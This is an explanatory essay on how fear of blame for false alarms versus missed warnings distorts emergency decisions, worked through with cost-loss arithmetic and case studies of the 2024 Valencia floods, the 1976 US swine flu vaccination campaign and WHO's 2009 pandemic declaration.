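# Blame for False Alarms and Blame for Missed Warnings in Emergency Decisions

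## The two errors and how to compare them

Public safety officials often have to decide how to respond to a danger before anyone can know whether it will occur. Suppose the head of a regional emergency service hears at noon that a river may flood a town that night. She can order an evacuation, which will cost money and disrupt thousands of lives, or she can wait. If she evacuates the town and the river does not flood it, she has raised a false alarm, which is a public warning or protective action that is not followed by the feared event. If she waits and the town floods, the result is a missed warning, which is a harmful event that occurs without the warning or protection that was possible beforehand.

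Both errors harm the public. The official is also blamed for them, and nothing ensures that the blame for each error matches the harm it did. If she expects to be treated far worse for one error, she has a reason to risk the other, regardless of how likely the river is to flood. Meteorologists, psychologists and scholars of public administration have each worked on a part of this problem. To tell whether blame has distorted a decision, we first need to know what the right decision was. In simple cases, we can work that out with a little arithmetic.

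### Four outcomes

The official can protect the town or not, and the river may flood or not, so there are four possible outcomes. C is the cost of protecting the town, and L is the loss if a flood hits it unprotected.

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Justified alarm: cost C | False alarm: cost C |
| **No alarm** | Missed warning: loss L | Justified silence: no cost |

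Weather forecasters have used this grid for decades under slightly different names. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, labels the cells hit, false alarm, miss and correct rejection, and gives them the same four costs. The justified alarm costs only C because the model assumes that protection works completely. The grid also assumes that the alarm doesn't affect whether the event occurs. That holds for floods and earthquakes but can fail for an epidemic, where a successful vaccination campaign may prevent the outbreak and so look exactly like a false alarm.

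The US National Weather Service scores its tornado forecasters on such a grid. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that 74 percent of the Service's tornado warnings over the previous five years were false alarms. Whether that is a bad record depends on C and L.

### When society should act

Suppose the chance of the flood is p. If the official acts, society pays C for certain. If she waits, it pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it pays p × L. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

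p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the social threshold: the probability of the event above which acting costs society less than waiting.

If an evacuation costs 10 million, in any currency, and would prevent a loss of 1,000 million in a flood, the social threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Over a hundred nights, each with a 1 percent chance of flooding, evacuating every time costs 1,000 million. Never evacuating costs the same on average, because one flood is expected. An official who evacuates every time will see no flood on about 99 of those nights. If the chance is 2 percent, evacuating every time still costs 1,000 million, but never evacuating costs 2,000 million on average. The official should then evacuate every time, even though about 98 of the hundred evacuations will look pointless the next morning.

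In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) ran the same calculation for Aesop's shepherd boy. C is $60, for six villagers who each lose an hour's work worth $10, and L is $600, for three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10 percent. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

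The figure of 99 false alarms in 100 applies to alarms right at the threshold. An official who acts at 1 percent will also act at 30 or 80 percent, and those alarms come true more often. Roulston and Smith show that if forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the share of false alarms would be half of one minus the threshold, or just under 50 percent here. But most forecasts of rare disasters are near zero, so the share of false alarms will be much closer to 99 percent.

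The simple rule needs adjusting before anyone applies it to a real town. If evacuation prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. Calculating L also requires putting a value on lives, and reasonable people can disagree widely about that value.

The C/L rule minimises the average loss, but a town may care more about avoiding one ruinous season. Stephenson simulated months of thirty daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes about one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster warned on 8 percent of the days on which nothing happened. Minimising the losses of a really bad month required warning on 23 percent of those days. On Stephenson's formula for the forecaster's skill, the extra false alarms raise the share of events caught from a little under half to about three quarters. So a society that dreads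 catastrophe more than steady expense has good reason to accept more false alarms than C/L implies.

Roulston and Smith, however, found a reason to raise the threshold for issuing warnings. People who have experienced many false alarms may stop obeying warnings, which then no longer protect them. In their simplest model, where compliance rises in step with the threshold and protection costs very little, the best threshold is about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. This result should be treated with caution, because in their more realistic model, with rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5 percent.

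It also isn't settled whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, as Aesop's villagers did. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect. But they also review work by the economists Simmons and Sutter, who linked high regional false-alarm ratios to a 29 to 40 percent rise in tornado deaths and injuries. In Trainor and colleagues' own survey, a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took shelter, but not how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. Those results are an odd fit for the theory that people count false alarms and lose patience.

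### What a single outcome can show

A single false alarm does not show that the official decided badly, because when the threshold for warning is low, nearly all justified alarms turn out to be false. She can also fail to warn of a disaster without being negligent. If the threshold is 1 percent and the chance of a flood is half a percent, she should wait, even though the town will flood on about one such night in two hundred.

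Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying that a decision under uncertainty is a bet, and its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. They still accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. A judge who cannot find out what the decision-maker knew may treat a bad result as a clue that the danger was visible beforehand, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. People can also learn about probabilities from the outcomes of repeated, similar decisions, much as a player learns about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards.

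Some made-up numbers show how strong a clue each error is to the official's judgment. Suppose that one official in twenty is careless and will sit still at a 5 percent chance of flooding, while the others wait only when the chance is half a percent. A flood after silence is ten times likelier under the careless official, so it raises the probability that the town's official was careless from 5 percent to about 34 percent. That justifies an inquiry, but the odds are still about two to one that the official was careful and unlucky. For false alarms, suppose that one official in twenty is jumpy and evacuates at a 0.1 percent chance, while the rest evacuate only at 2 percent. Nothing happens after 99.9 percent of the jumpy official's alarms and 98 percent of everyone else's, so a false alarm leaves the probability that the official is jumpy almost unchanged at 5 percent.

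For rare dangers, then, a missed warning is real though inconclusive evidence about the official, while a false alarm is almost no evidence. A longer record does not help much. Even if an official correctly estimates a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, a run of a hundred alarms will produce no disaster more than a third of the time. Rejecting the estimate at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about three hundred false alarms in a row, which is more evacuations than any official orders.

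People who judge officials after the event are prone to three biases. Omission bias makes them judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by not acting. Outcome bias makes them judge a decision by how things turned out, not by what was known when the official made it. Hindsight bias makes them see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. The last two are easy to confuse. If the chance of a flood was half a percent, someone who later thinks it was obviously 20 percent has hindsight bias, while someone who accepts the half-percent figure but condemns the official because people drowned has outcome bias.

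### What blame consists of

The word "blame" has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when people say a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, they may mean only that it caused the damage. Blame between people is a response to someone's wrong or objectionable conduct. An official who made a sound decision under uncertainty that turned out badly may have helped cause a disaster without doing anything wrong, and much of the argument afterward is about which sense of blame applies to her.

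Blame from other people has consequences for an official. Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. These can be formal, such as fines, disciplinary measures, civil damages and criminal penalties, or informal, such as having to explain himself in front of television cameras or having his career ruined by bad publicity.

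The forums can likewise be formal or informal. Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, class the media as informal, and courts, accident investigators and political inquiries as formal because they have official authority to assess responsibility. In practice, the two kinds affect each other. Press coverage influences investigators' work, and an inquiry's findings tend to increase the blame on the politicians in charge, even when its official purpose is to learn lessons.

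The most visible penalty is loss of office, which can come quickly or years later. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2002 over the Netherlands' part in the failure to protect Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. Kuipers and Brändström cite a long-run study in which only 30 percent of executives who faced a call to resign finished their term, although most calls did not lead directly to a resignation. The study seems to cover resignation calls of all kinds, so the figure does not isolate the effect of mishandling an emergency.

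Prosecution is rarer and slower. Bovens mentions the French scandal over blood products contaminated with HIV, in which public officials had to appear before criminal courts. Damages can be enormous, at least for companies. BP settled for $20 billion six years after its 2010 oil spill. Ridicule requires no legal authority, and an official who evacuated a town for a disaster that didn't happen is an easy target. Lost credibility, unlike the other penalties, also harms the public, because people who no longer believe the official may stay at home when the next flood is real.

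The floods of 29 October 2024 in the Spanish region of Valencia show how differently the forums can judge the same conduct. About 230 people died. The alert reached residents' phones at 8.11 in the evening, according to Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025) (DANA is the Spanish acronym for the type of storm). The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had spent several hours that day at lunch with a journalist. He resigned in November 2025 after a year of public scrutiny. In February 2026 the investigating judge moved to put him on trial for negligence, according to AFP's *Spanish judge moves to try ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026). Three weeks later a court refused to allow the trial because it found no evidence that he had broken the law, according to The Local's *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026). The refusal spared him only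 the formal part of the penalty, since he had already lost his office.

Bovens observes that many officials anticipate a forum's bad verdict and change their policy in advance. That can be healthy, and it is much of the reason for having accountability. But when the expected penalties are out of proportion to the harms, an official's personal threshold, the probability at which acting becomes the safer choice for her, can be far from C/L.

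### Other reasons for delay

Officials may delay a warning for reasons other than fear of blame. One is that protection can be expensive. If the evacuation in the example cost 100 million instead of 10 million, the social threshold would be 10 percent, and an official would be right to wait at 5 percent. She may also expect a much better forecast in three hours and judge that the town can safely wait, or worry, as Roulston and Smith do, that false alarms will make people less willing to obey.

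And sometimes officials don't know what they are doing. The judge in the Valencia case has accused Salomé Pradas, the regional minister then responsible for emergencies, of negligence. Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reports her defence that the regional government did not have enough information to alert the public, but the judge rejected it. In another ruling, the judge held that Pradas and her head of emergencies showed a barely excusable ignorance of the decisions open to them and of the phone-alert system itself, according to Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*. These are an investigating judge's findings, not a verdict. If they are right, the alert was late at least partly because the people in charge did not understand their options or the alert system, and different penalties for false alarms would not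 have fixed that on the night.

Fear of blame leads to a more specific prediction, which is that the decision should change if p, C and L stay the same and only the consequences for the official after each kind of error change. Real emergencies almost never allow such a clean comparison. The next best evidence is what officials said and wrote at the time about the criticism they expected, and whether they behaved differently after seeing a colleague punished for one of the two errors.

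## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the US government would vaccinate the whole population against a strain of influenza that had so far killed one soldier. The pandemic he feared never came, so the campaign was a false alarm, and the vaccine harmed some of the people who received it. Two outsiders, Neustadt and Fineberg, later reconstructed the episode for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. Their book, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), draws on official files and on interviews with as many participants as they could reach, and they asked the decision-makers what criticism they had expected. The interviews need some caution, because people who know how events turned out may overestimate their own foresight.

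### From Fort Dix to Washington

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. On 4 February Private David Lewis left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. Eight days later the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus in samples from four recruits, including Lewis. The virus was related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another, though only thirteen besides Lewis fell ill. By March, investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world.

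On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, put this evidence to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts. They had little time, because manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's batch. Sencer and the head of the campaign at the CDC, Donald Millar, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that if the breeders had slaughtered their roosters as usual, production could not have resumed for several months. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it to people, but it did not settle whether they should give it.

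Sencer's staff had already thought about blame. One of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, millions of people would be angry that they couldn't get their shots in time, and if it didn't, the public would accuse the CDC of wasting money and "crying wolf". John Seal, of the National Institutes of Health, recalled that either he or Harry Meyer, the government's vaccine regulator, warned Sencer that if people died in a pandemic and it came out that "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator", the public would take that to mean that officials had done nothing.

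Sencer finished a nine-page memo on 13 March, and it went through David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to the White House. He began with the death toll of 1918, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, and called the situation "go or no go". According to Neustadt and Fineberg, he then set out four options, the first three of which were to do nothing, to run a minimal programme, and to run a campaign entirely through government. He recommended the fourth, in which the federal government would buy vaccine for everyone and both public clinics and private doctors would inject it. Sencer and Millar list the options in a different order and with different contents, but they were writing thirty years later. Neustadt and Fineberg's account is safer to rely on because they reprinted the memo in full.

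One of Sencer's arguments compared the two errors directly: "The Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." Neustadt and Fineberg list this among his objections to doing nothing, while Sencer and Millar give it as a reason for the mass campaign and add "if a pandemic should occur" at the end. In either version, few people would dispute that deaths are worse than wasted money, but Sencer left out how likely each error was. Without that, the same argument could justify vaccinating everyone against a one-in-a-million danger. He also assumed that an unnecessary campaign would do no harm beyond wasting money, and he judged the two errors by what the Administration could tolerate, which may differ from how much they would harm the public.

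### The experts' unspoken odds

Most members of the advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, according to Neustadt and Fineberg. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist who attended the meeting, thought it very likely. They did not debate these estimates at the meeting because they regarded them as personal hunches rather than scientific facts, and they disclosed them only in interviews after the campaign had ended. They also did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. If each was 2 percent, the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

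With no written odds to pass on, officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up the government. On 10 March, most of the experts thought there would probably be no pandemic. On 15 March, Mathews asked James Dickson, a senior health official, for the probability, and Dickson answered "unknown". That day Mathews wrote to the White House budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

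Mathews later said that the exact figure would have made no difference to him. After a pandemic, he said, a politician could not tell voters that the government had done nothing because the probability was "just two or five percent". His personal threshold for acting was therefore close to zero, but the social threshold may well have been below 2 percent. By the rule p > C/L, spending $135 million at a 2 percent risk makes sense if it would prevent a loss of more than $6.75 billion. If vaccination would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic, a tenth of the American toll in 1918, the campaign was worth its budget as long as each life was valued at more than $135,000. Because fear of the voters and a rough calculation of the public interest both favoured acting, the decision to act is poor evidence that blame distorted anyone's judgement.

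The lack of a numerical probability did more damage later. On 19 July, after months without another outbreak, Ford asked his chief health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". By then most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability first described as "unknown" could not be reported as falling. Ford took the answer as conclusive and continued the campaign. Sencer and Millar mention a formal poll of scientists on whether to continue, but it took place only in the early autumn, after Congress had passed two laws to support the campaign.

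### Ford's announcement

Ford met his advisers on 22 March, the day before he lost the North Carolina primary to Ronald Reagan. Several of them warned him that he would look like an alarmist who had wasted public money if no pandemic came, and that critics would say he hadn't done enough if one did. But turning Sencer down was also dangerous, because the memo was likely to leak. "That memo's a gun to our head," one participant remembered thinking. Neustadt and Fineberg write that in retrospect the memo looks designed to force an administration in political trouble to act, although Sencer's colleagues doubted that he had intended this.

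The evidence is weaker that fear of a leak influenced Ford himself. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that he would always rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it", and they concluded that he wanted to protect the public and was not playing party politics. He also postponed the decision for two days to hear from scientists outside the government.

On 24 March the scientists came to the White House. They included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and heard none. Several of those present thought the decision had already been made and they were there as props. One later regretted not telling Ford to wait until the threat was real. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had pressed hardest for delay, was not invited. Ford went straight from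 the meeting to the press room, with Salk and Sabin beside him, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### Making, storing and injecting the vaccine

Ford had approved three steps together: manufacturers would make the vaccine, states would plan clinics, and the clinics would inject everyone. Only manufacturing had to start in March, because only it depended on the egg supply. The manufacturers did not expect to deliver any vaccine until the summer, so Ford could have waited months to decide whether to inject it, with almost no disadvantage.

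Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, had suggested something similar. He didn't want to put foreign material into 200 million bodies without clear need, and he proposed storing the vaccine unless the virus reappeared. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was in the room on 10 March, he also asked what evidence would make officials switch from one plan to the other, and nobody answered him.

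A little algebra shows what the dispute turned on. Both plans pay for making the vaccine. Let V be the cost of injecting everyone, including any side effects, and let D be the extra loss if injections begin only after the virus returns. Injecting everyone straight away costs V for certain. Storing the vaccine costs nothing more if the virus stays away and V + D if it returns, or p × (V + D) on average. Storage is therefore cheaper when

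p < V/(V + D).

If delay would do no harm, D is zero and storage is always at least as good. If D is nine times V, storage is better only when the chance of a pandemic is below 10 percent, a figure in the middle of the range that experts gave privately.

Storing the vaccine would have saved little of the federal budget, since about $100 million of Sencer's estimated $134 million was for the vaccine itself. The larger benefits would have been fewer side effects and more time for health workers to deal with other diseases.

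Sencer argued against storing the vaccine because he thought D would be enormous. A vaccinated person takes two weeks to become immune, while influenza makes people ill within days and could spread across the country by plane. His staff estimated that vaccinating the country would take two or three months, by which time a pandemic strain would already be everywhere. His argument has some historical support. Dehner (2010) notes in *WHO Knows Best?* that in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, no country vaccinated enough people before the disease peaked.

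Sabin, who had backed Ford in March, had changed his mind by May. At a meeting of government advisers in June, he argued that trained volunteers could vaccinate an entire area in a day or two if officials organised them beforehand. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that he could have covered his state in six weeks. In their study, CDC staff assumed a six-day working week and a largely new workforce, which probably made vaccinating from a stockpile look slower than it needed to be. But the real campaign vaccinated only 6.4 million people in the second week of November. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken 31 weeks. People would surely have come forward faster in a real pandemic, but Sabin's estimate of one or two days still looks very optimistic.

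Sencer may have been right that injections should begin before a second outbreak, but Ford didn't have to promise them in March. His aide James Cavanaugh asked about ordering the vaccine first and deciding later how to use it. A health official told him that the virus would spread too fast for that. The speed of the virus was still no reason to commit before there was any vaccine to inject. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no point in making the president decide twice.

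Officials may also have rejected storage because they feared blame, as the refrigerator warning suggests. If a pandemic killed people while doses sat in storage, everyone would know what officials could have done, and the blame might be worse than if they had never ordered the vaccine. Nobody can show that this fear decided the matter, because Sencer also had medical reasons for rejecting storage. But the decision about storage is where fear of blame and the public interest were most likely to favor different choices.

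### Liability and the late start

The vaccine's manufacturers also worried about blame, in the form of lawsuits. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the drug company Wyeth to the family of an infant who contracted polio after vaccination, because the company had not adequately warned of the risk. In January 1976, before anyone had identified the Fort Dix virus, the CDC proposed that the government protect manufacturers or compensate people injured by vaccines. Sencer and Millar say the proposal came back with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem."

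In a crucial call that Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology dates to 25 June, an insurance industry spokesman told federal officials that none of the four manufacturers would have liability cover for swine flu vaccine after 1 July. The insurers were less afraid of losing cases than of the legal cost of fighting a huge number of baseless ones. One company president said the government should carry the risk if the danger was real. The manufacturers kept producing vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it.

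Congress had little sympathy for drug companies or insurers until early August, when a mysterious respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days, it seemed possible that the disease was swine flu. The CDC ruled that out by 5 August, but support for the bill had already grown, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the new law, people with claims would sue the federal government, which could recover money from negligent companies. This was an early version of the legal protection that governments have since given to makers of emergency vaccines.

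The dispute is unusually close to a clean test of how liability affects behaviour. Between July and late August, the vaccine stayed the same and a pandemic became, if anything, less likely. But who would pay for the lawsuits changed, and the companies, which had refused to bottle the vaccine, began bottling it. Because the companies were protecting their finances, the episode is weaker evidence of how officials behave when they fear for their reputations.

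### Vaccination, suspension and Sencer's removal

The new law took effect on 1 October, and vaccination began that day. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Millar explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. Tests cleared the vaccine, and Ford had his shot on television on 14 October. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the CDC for not publishing such death rates beforehand, even though its staff had discussed this kind of coincidence. Officials had kept quiet partly because they feared the information would put people off vaccination.

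In November doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. Reports followed from Alabama and New Jersey, and a quick CDC survey suggested that the vaccine had raised the risk of the syndrome. By then investigators had found only one further human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. With no pandemic to justify the risk, Cooper suspended the campaign on 16 December.

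More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in ten weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Sencer and Millar put the total at 45 million. In January 1977 the CDC's advisers estimated the risk of Guillain-Barré at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a similar later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. For 45 million people, these rates imply about 450 extra cases and 20 deaths.

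Ford lost the November election, though swine flu was hardly an issue in it, and Califano took over the health department in January 1977. His team decided to replace Sencer, partly because swine flu had weakened his standing and partly because he had run the CDC for more than ten years. They told him privately on 4 February. Three days later the news leaked during a televised public meeting on flu vaccine, and reporters watched Califano take Sencer aside and talk to him against a wall. It looked to many viewers as if Califano had sacked him on the spot for the swine flu campaign. A leading epidemiologist said that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Other health officials could easily see his removal as a penalty for a false alarm, though a new administration might have replaced him anyway.

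### Why the World Health Organization waited

On 7 and 8 April 1976, influenza experts met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and reviewed nearly the same evidence. They told governments that public alarm was not justified. The first option they listed for countries that could make the vaccine was to store it in bulk and watch for more cases. This was essentially Alexander's plan, and it looks wise because no pandemic came.

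Dehner argues that the experts had little choice but to wait. Britain made just over a million doses of flu vaccine a year and could perhaps have made three million, while most countries could make none. The experts also worried that some countries would turn to live-virus vaccines, which were easier to produce but contained viruses that might mutate or combine with other strains. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox programme and met European manufacturers that spring, wrote in 1979 that the decision to wait might look rational but he knew it "to have been borne of necessity".

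Dehner finds signs that the experts then adjusted the science to fit their conclusions. As they revised their report, they removed references to person-to-person spread and highlighted a British experiment in which the virus made six volunteers only mildly ill. But Walter Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief, who helped write the report, told Dehner that he agreed with its conclusions and that the lack of new cases by April was real evidence, even with patchy surveillance. If the virus had spread, however, most countries would have had no vaccine in time, as in 1957 and 1968. The WHO's decision turned out better than Ford's, but this doesn't prove that the WHO judged well or that Ford judged poorly.

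### Which criticisms would survive a pandemic

Five days after the suspension, Harry Schwartz of the *New York Times* called the campaign a "fiasco", and the label lasted. He blamed political expediency, overconfident experts, and health officials who wanted to show what they could do. Sencer and Millar replied in 2006 that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. They described the risk of unnecessary costs as minimal because the campaign cost only $137 million, a figure that leaves out the harm to people whom the vaccine paralysed. They conceded that Ford's prominent role was a mistake, because it made the campaign look political and made it harder to stop, and that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved serious debate.

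One way to separate bad decisions from bad luck is to ask which complaints would still hold if the pandemic had arrived in November 1976. The complaint that the government prepared for a disease that never came would not hold, nor would most of the complaints about money. The chance of a pandemic was 2 to 20 percent, so the most likely result was always that none would occur.

If a pandemic had come, other complaints would remain, and some would be worse. In March several scientists had urged the government to test two doses on children, but the first trials tested only one, which worked poorly. By November there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve. A liability dispute that the CDC had foreseen in January delayed the start of the campaign until October, although the deadly wave of 1918 had begun in August. Above all, officials never recorded the experts' estimates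 of the odds of a pandemic or agreed on what evidence would make them stop. Neustadt and Fineberg were right to criticise both failures, regardless of whether a pandemic followed.

The Guillain-Barré cases are harder to classify. Nobody in March could have known how often the vaccine would cause the syndrome, and in a severe pandemic the benefits would have far outweighed the harm from 450 extra cases. But Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance centre, had expected some neurological complications and had listed Guillain-Barré as a likely one. His superiors never worked out what they would do if a rare side effect appeared without a pandemic.

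## The 2009 influenza pandemic declaration and its aftermath

In 2009 another new swine influenza virus appeared, and unlike the 1976 virus it spread around the world. On 11 June Margaret Chan, the director-general of WHO, declared a pandemic, the first in over forty years. Most people who caught the virus were only mildly ill, and within a year European parliamentarians were accusing WHO of spreading needless fear and wasting public money. In 2014, still under Chan, WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. That delay can be seen as an overcorrection after the criticism of its influenza response.

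### From the first cases to Phase 5

*Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011) is the fullest account of WHO's conduct. A committee of outside experts wrote it under Harvey Fineberg, who had also co-written the history of the 1976 campaign.

In the spring of 2009, Mexican officials noticed more influenza-like illness than usual for the end of the season. One outbreak, in the pig-farming community of La Gloria, reached 444 cases among about 2,600 people by 6 April. Meanwhile, two children in southern California had recovered from an influenza of unknown type. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical. By the next day, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. Young, previously healthy people were becoming severely ill.

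Chan had two ways to raise the alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 194 countries, she could declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an Emergency Committee of outside experts. She could also raise the pandemic alert, which followed WHO's six-phase scale for influenza. She declared the emergency on 25 April, two days after the laboratories matched the viruses, but left the alert at Phase 3. She raised it to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 on 29 April, when nine countries had a total of 148 confirmed cases. Phase 5 meant that the virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required sustained spread in a second region.

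### Governments ask WHO to wait

That second region seemed close when health ministers met in Geneva on 18 May. Japan's case count had jumped to more than 130 in four days, and most new cases were high-school students who had not been abroad. But Britain, China, Japan, Mexico and other countries urged Chan to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic. She replied that she would follow her member states' instructions, according to CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response*.

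Some of their reasons concerned real harm that a declaration could do. Alan Johnson, the British health secretary, warned that Phase 6 could make manufacturers switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine. Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so the switch might cause more deaths than the new virus. Mexico had already shut down much of its economy for several days, and its health minister said that people took a higher phase to mean that "things are worse". In terms of the flood example, these ministers were saying that C, the cost of the alarm, was higher than WHO's rules allowed for. They also feared panic, for which their voters would blame them.

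WHO held off on declaring Phase 6. On 22 May its influenza chief, Keiji Fukuda, told reporters that some countries thought the declaration would alarm people unduly when most patients were only mildly ill, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO sticks with current pandemic alert phase* (2009). (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.) Four days later, WHO announced that it would ask outside experts whether to revise the phases (CIDRAP News, *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases*, 2009), even though the virus now seemed to be spreading within communities in Japan and Spain.

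Chan declared Phase 6 on 11 June, on the unanimous advice of her Emergency Committee. By then, 74 countries had reported 28,774 confirmed cases and 144 deaths, according to UN News (2009). WHO's review committee concluded that she had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. If the Japanese outbreak already met the definition in mid-May, the delay lasted about three weeks. The delay probably did little harm, because WHO had the first candidate vaccine viruses ready within 32 days of the April emergency declaration. But it shows that governments were pressing WHO to avoid a false alarm before anyone had accused it of raising one.

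### An alarm about spread

The phases measured how widely the virus had spread, regardless of how many people it killed. Fukuda explained this two days before the declaration, and when Chan announced the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

Many governments, however, had written their pandemic plans for something much worse. Planners had worried for years about H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparations until 2007, later said that the planning had always assumed a severe event, and that by moving to Phase 6 WHO told governments to start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". Several European countries also had "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, a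 decision based on the virus's geographic spread.

This is why people still disagree about whether the 2009 declaration was a false alarm. A new virus had already spread worldwide when WHO declared a pandemic, but what people feared when they heard that word never happened.

WHO had no reliable measure of severity to add to its scale. Dividing deaths by cases gives about 6 percent for Mexico on 24 April, 0.9 percent for the world on 18 May and 0.5 percent on 11 June. In a 2010 commentary, the risk communication consultants Lanard and Sandman wrote that something like 99.98 percent of infected people recovered, which implies a death rate of 0.02 percent. The early figures were too high mainly because doctors had found the sickest patients first. But other evidence from those months was alarming. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, of whom 41 percent died. As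 late as August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times what later estimates found.

WHO made the confusion worse by editing its website. Until early May 2009, one page described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff then replaced that description, without notice or explanation, with text saying that pandemics could be mild or severe. WHO had also published new guidance on the pandemic phases in late April, just as the virus emerged. Critics concluded that it had relaxed its criteria so that it could declare a pandemic.

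Lanard and Sandman agree that earlier WHO documents had included severity, and they accuse WHO of misleading people by denying it. They also argue that the critics had the effect of the revision backwards. Under the 1999 guidance, WHO would have declared a pandemic once the virus had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, provided that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2009 virus met that test well before June, but the new wording about geographical spread allowed WHO to wait.

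### Exaggeration, waste and undisclosed ties

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians from 47 countries. Wodarg and thirteen colleagues accused drug companies of pressing WHO and governments into wasting health budgets and exposing people to poorly tested vaccines, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO, vaccine group deny pandemic scare charges* (2010).

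Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician, led the Assembly's inquiry. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, wrote that WHO had "vastly overrated" the pandemic's seriousness, though he did not call the pandemic a fake. He also wrote that governments had wasted large sums, and that WHO's refusal to name the members of the Emergency Committee made it impossible to check them for ties to industry. Mara (2010), in *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, reported that the Assembly adopted his resolution by 60 votes to 1, with one abstention.

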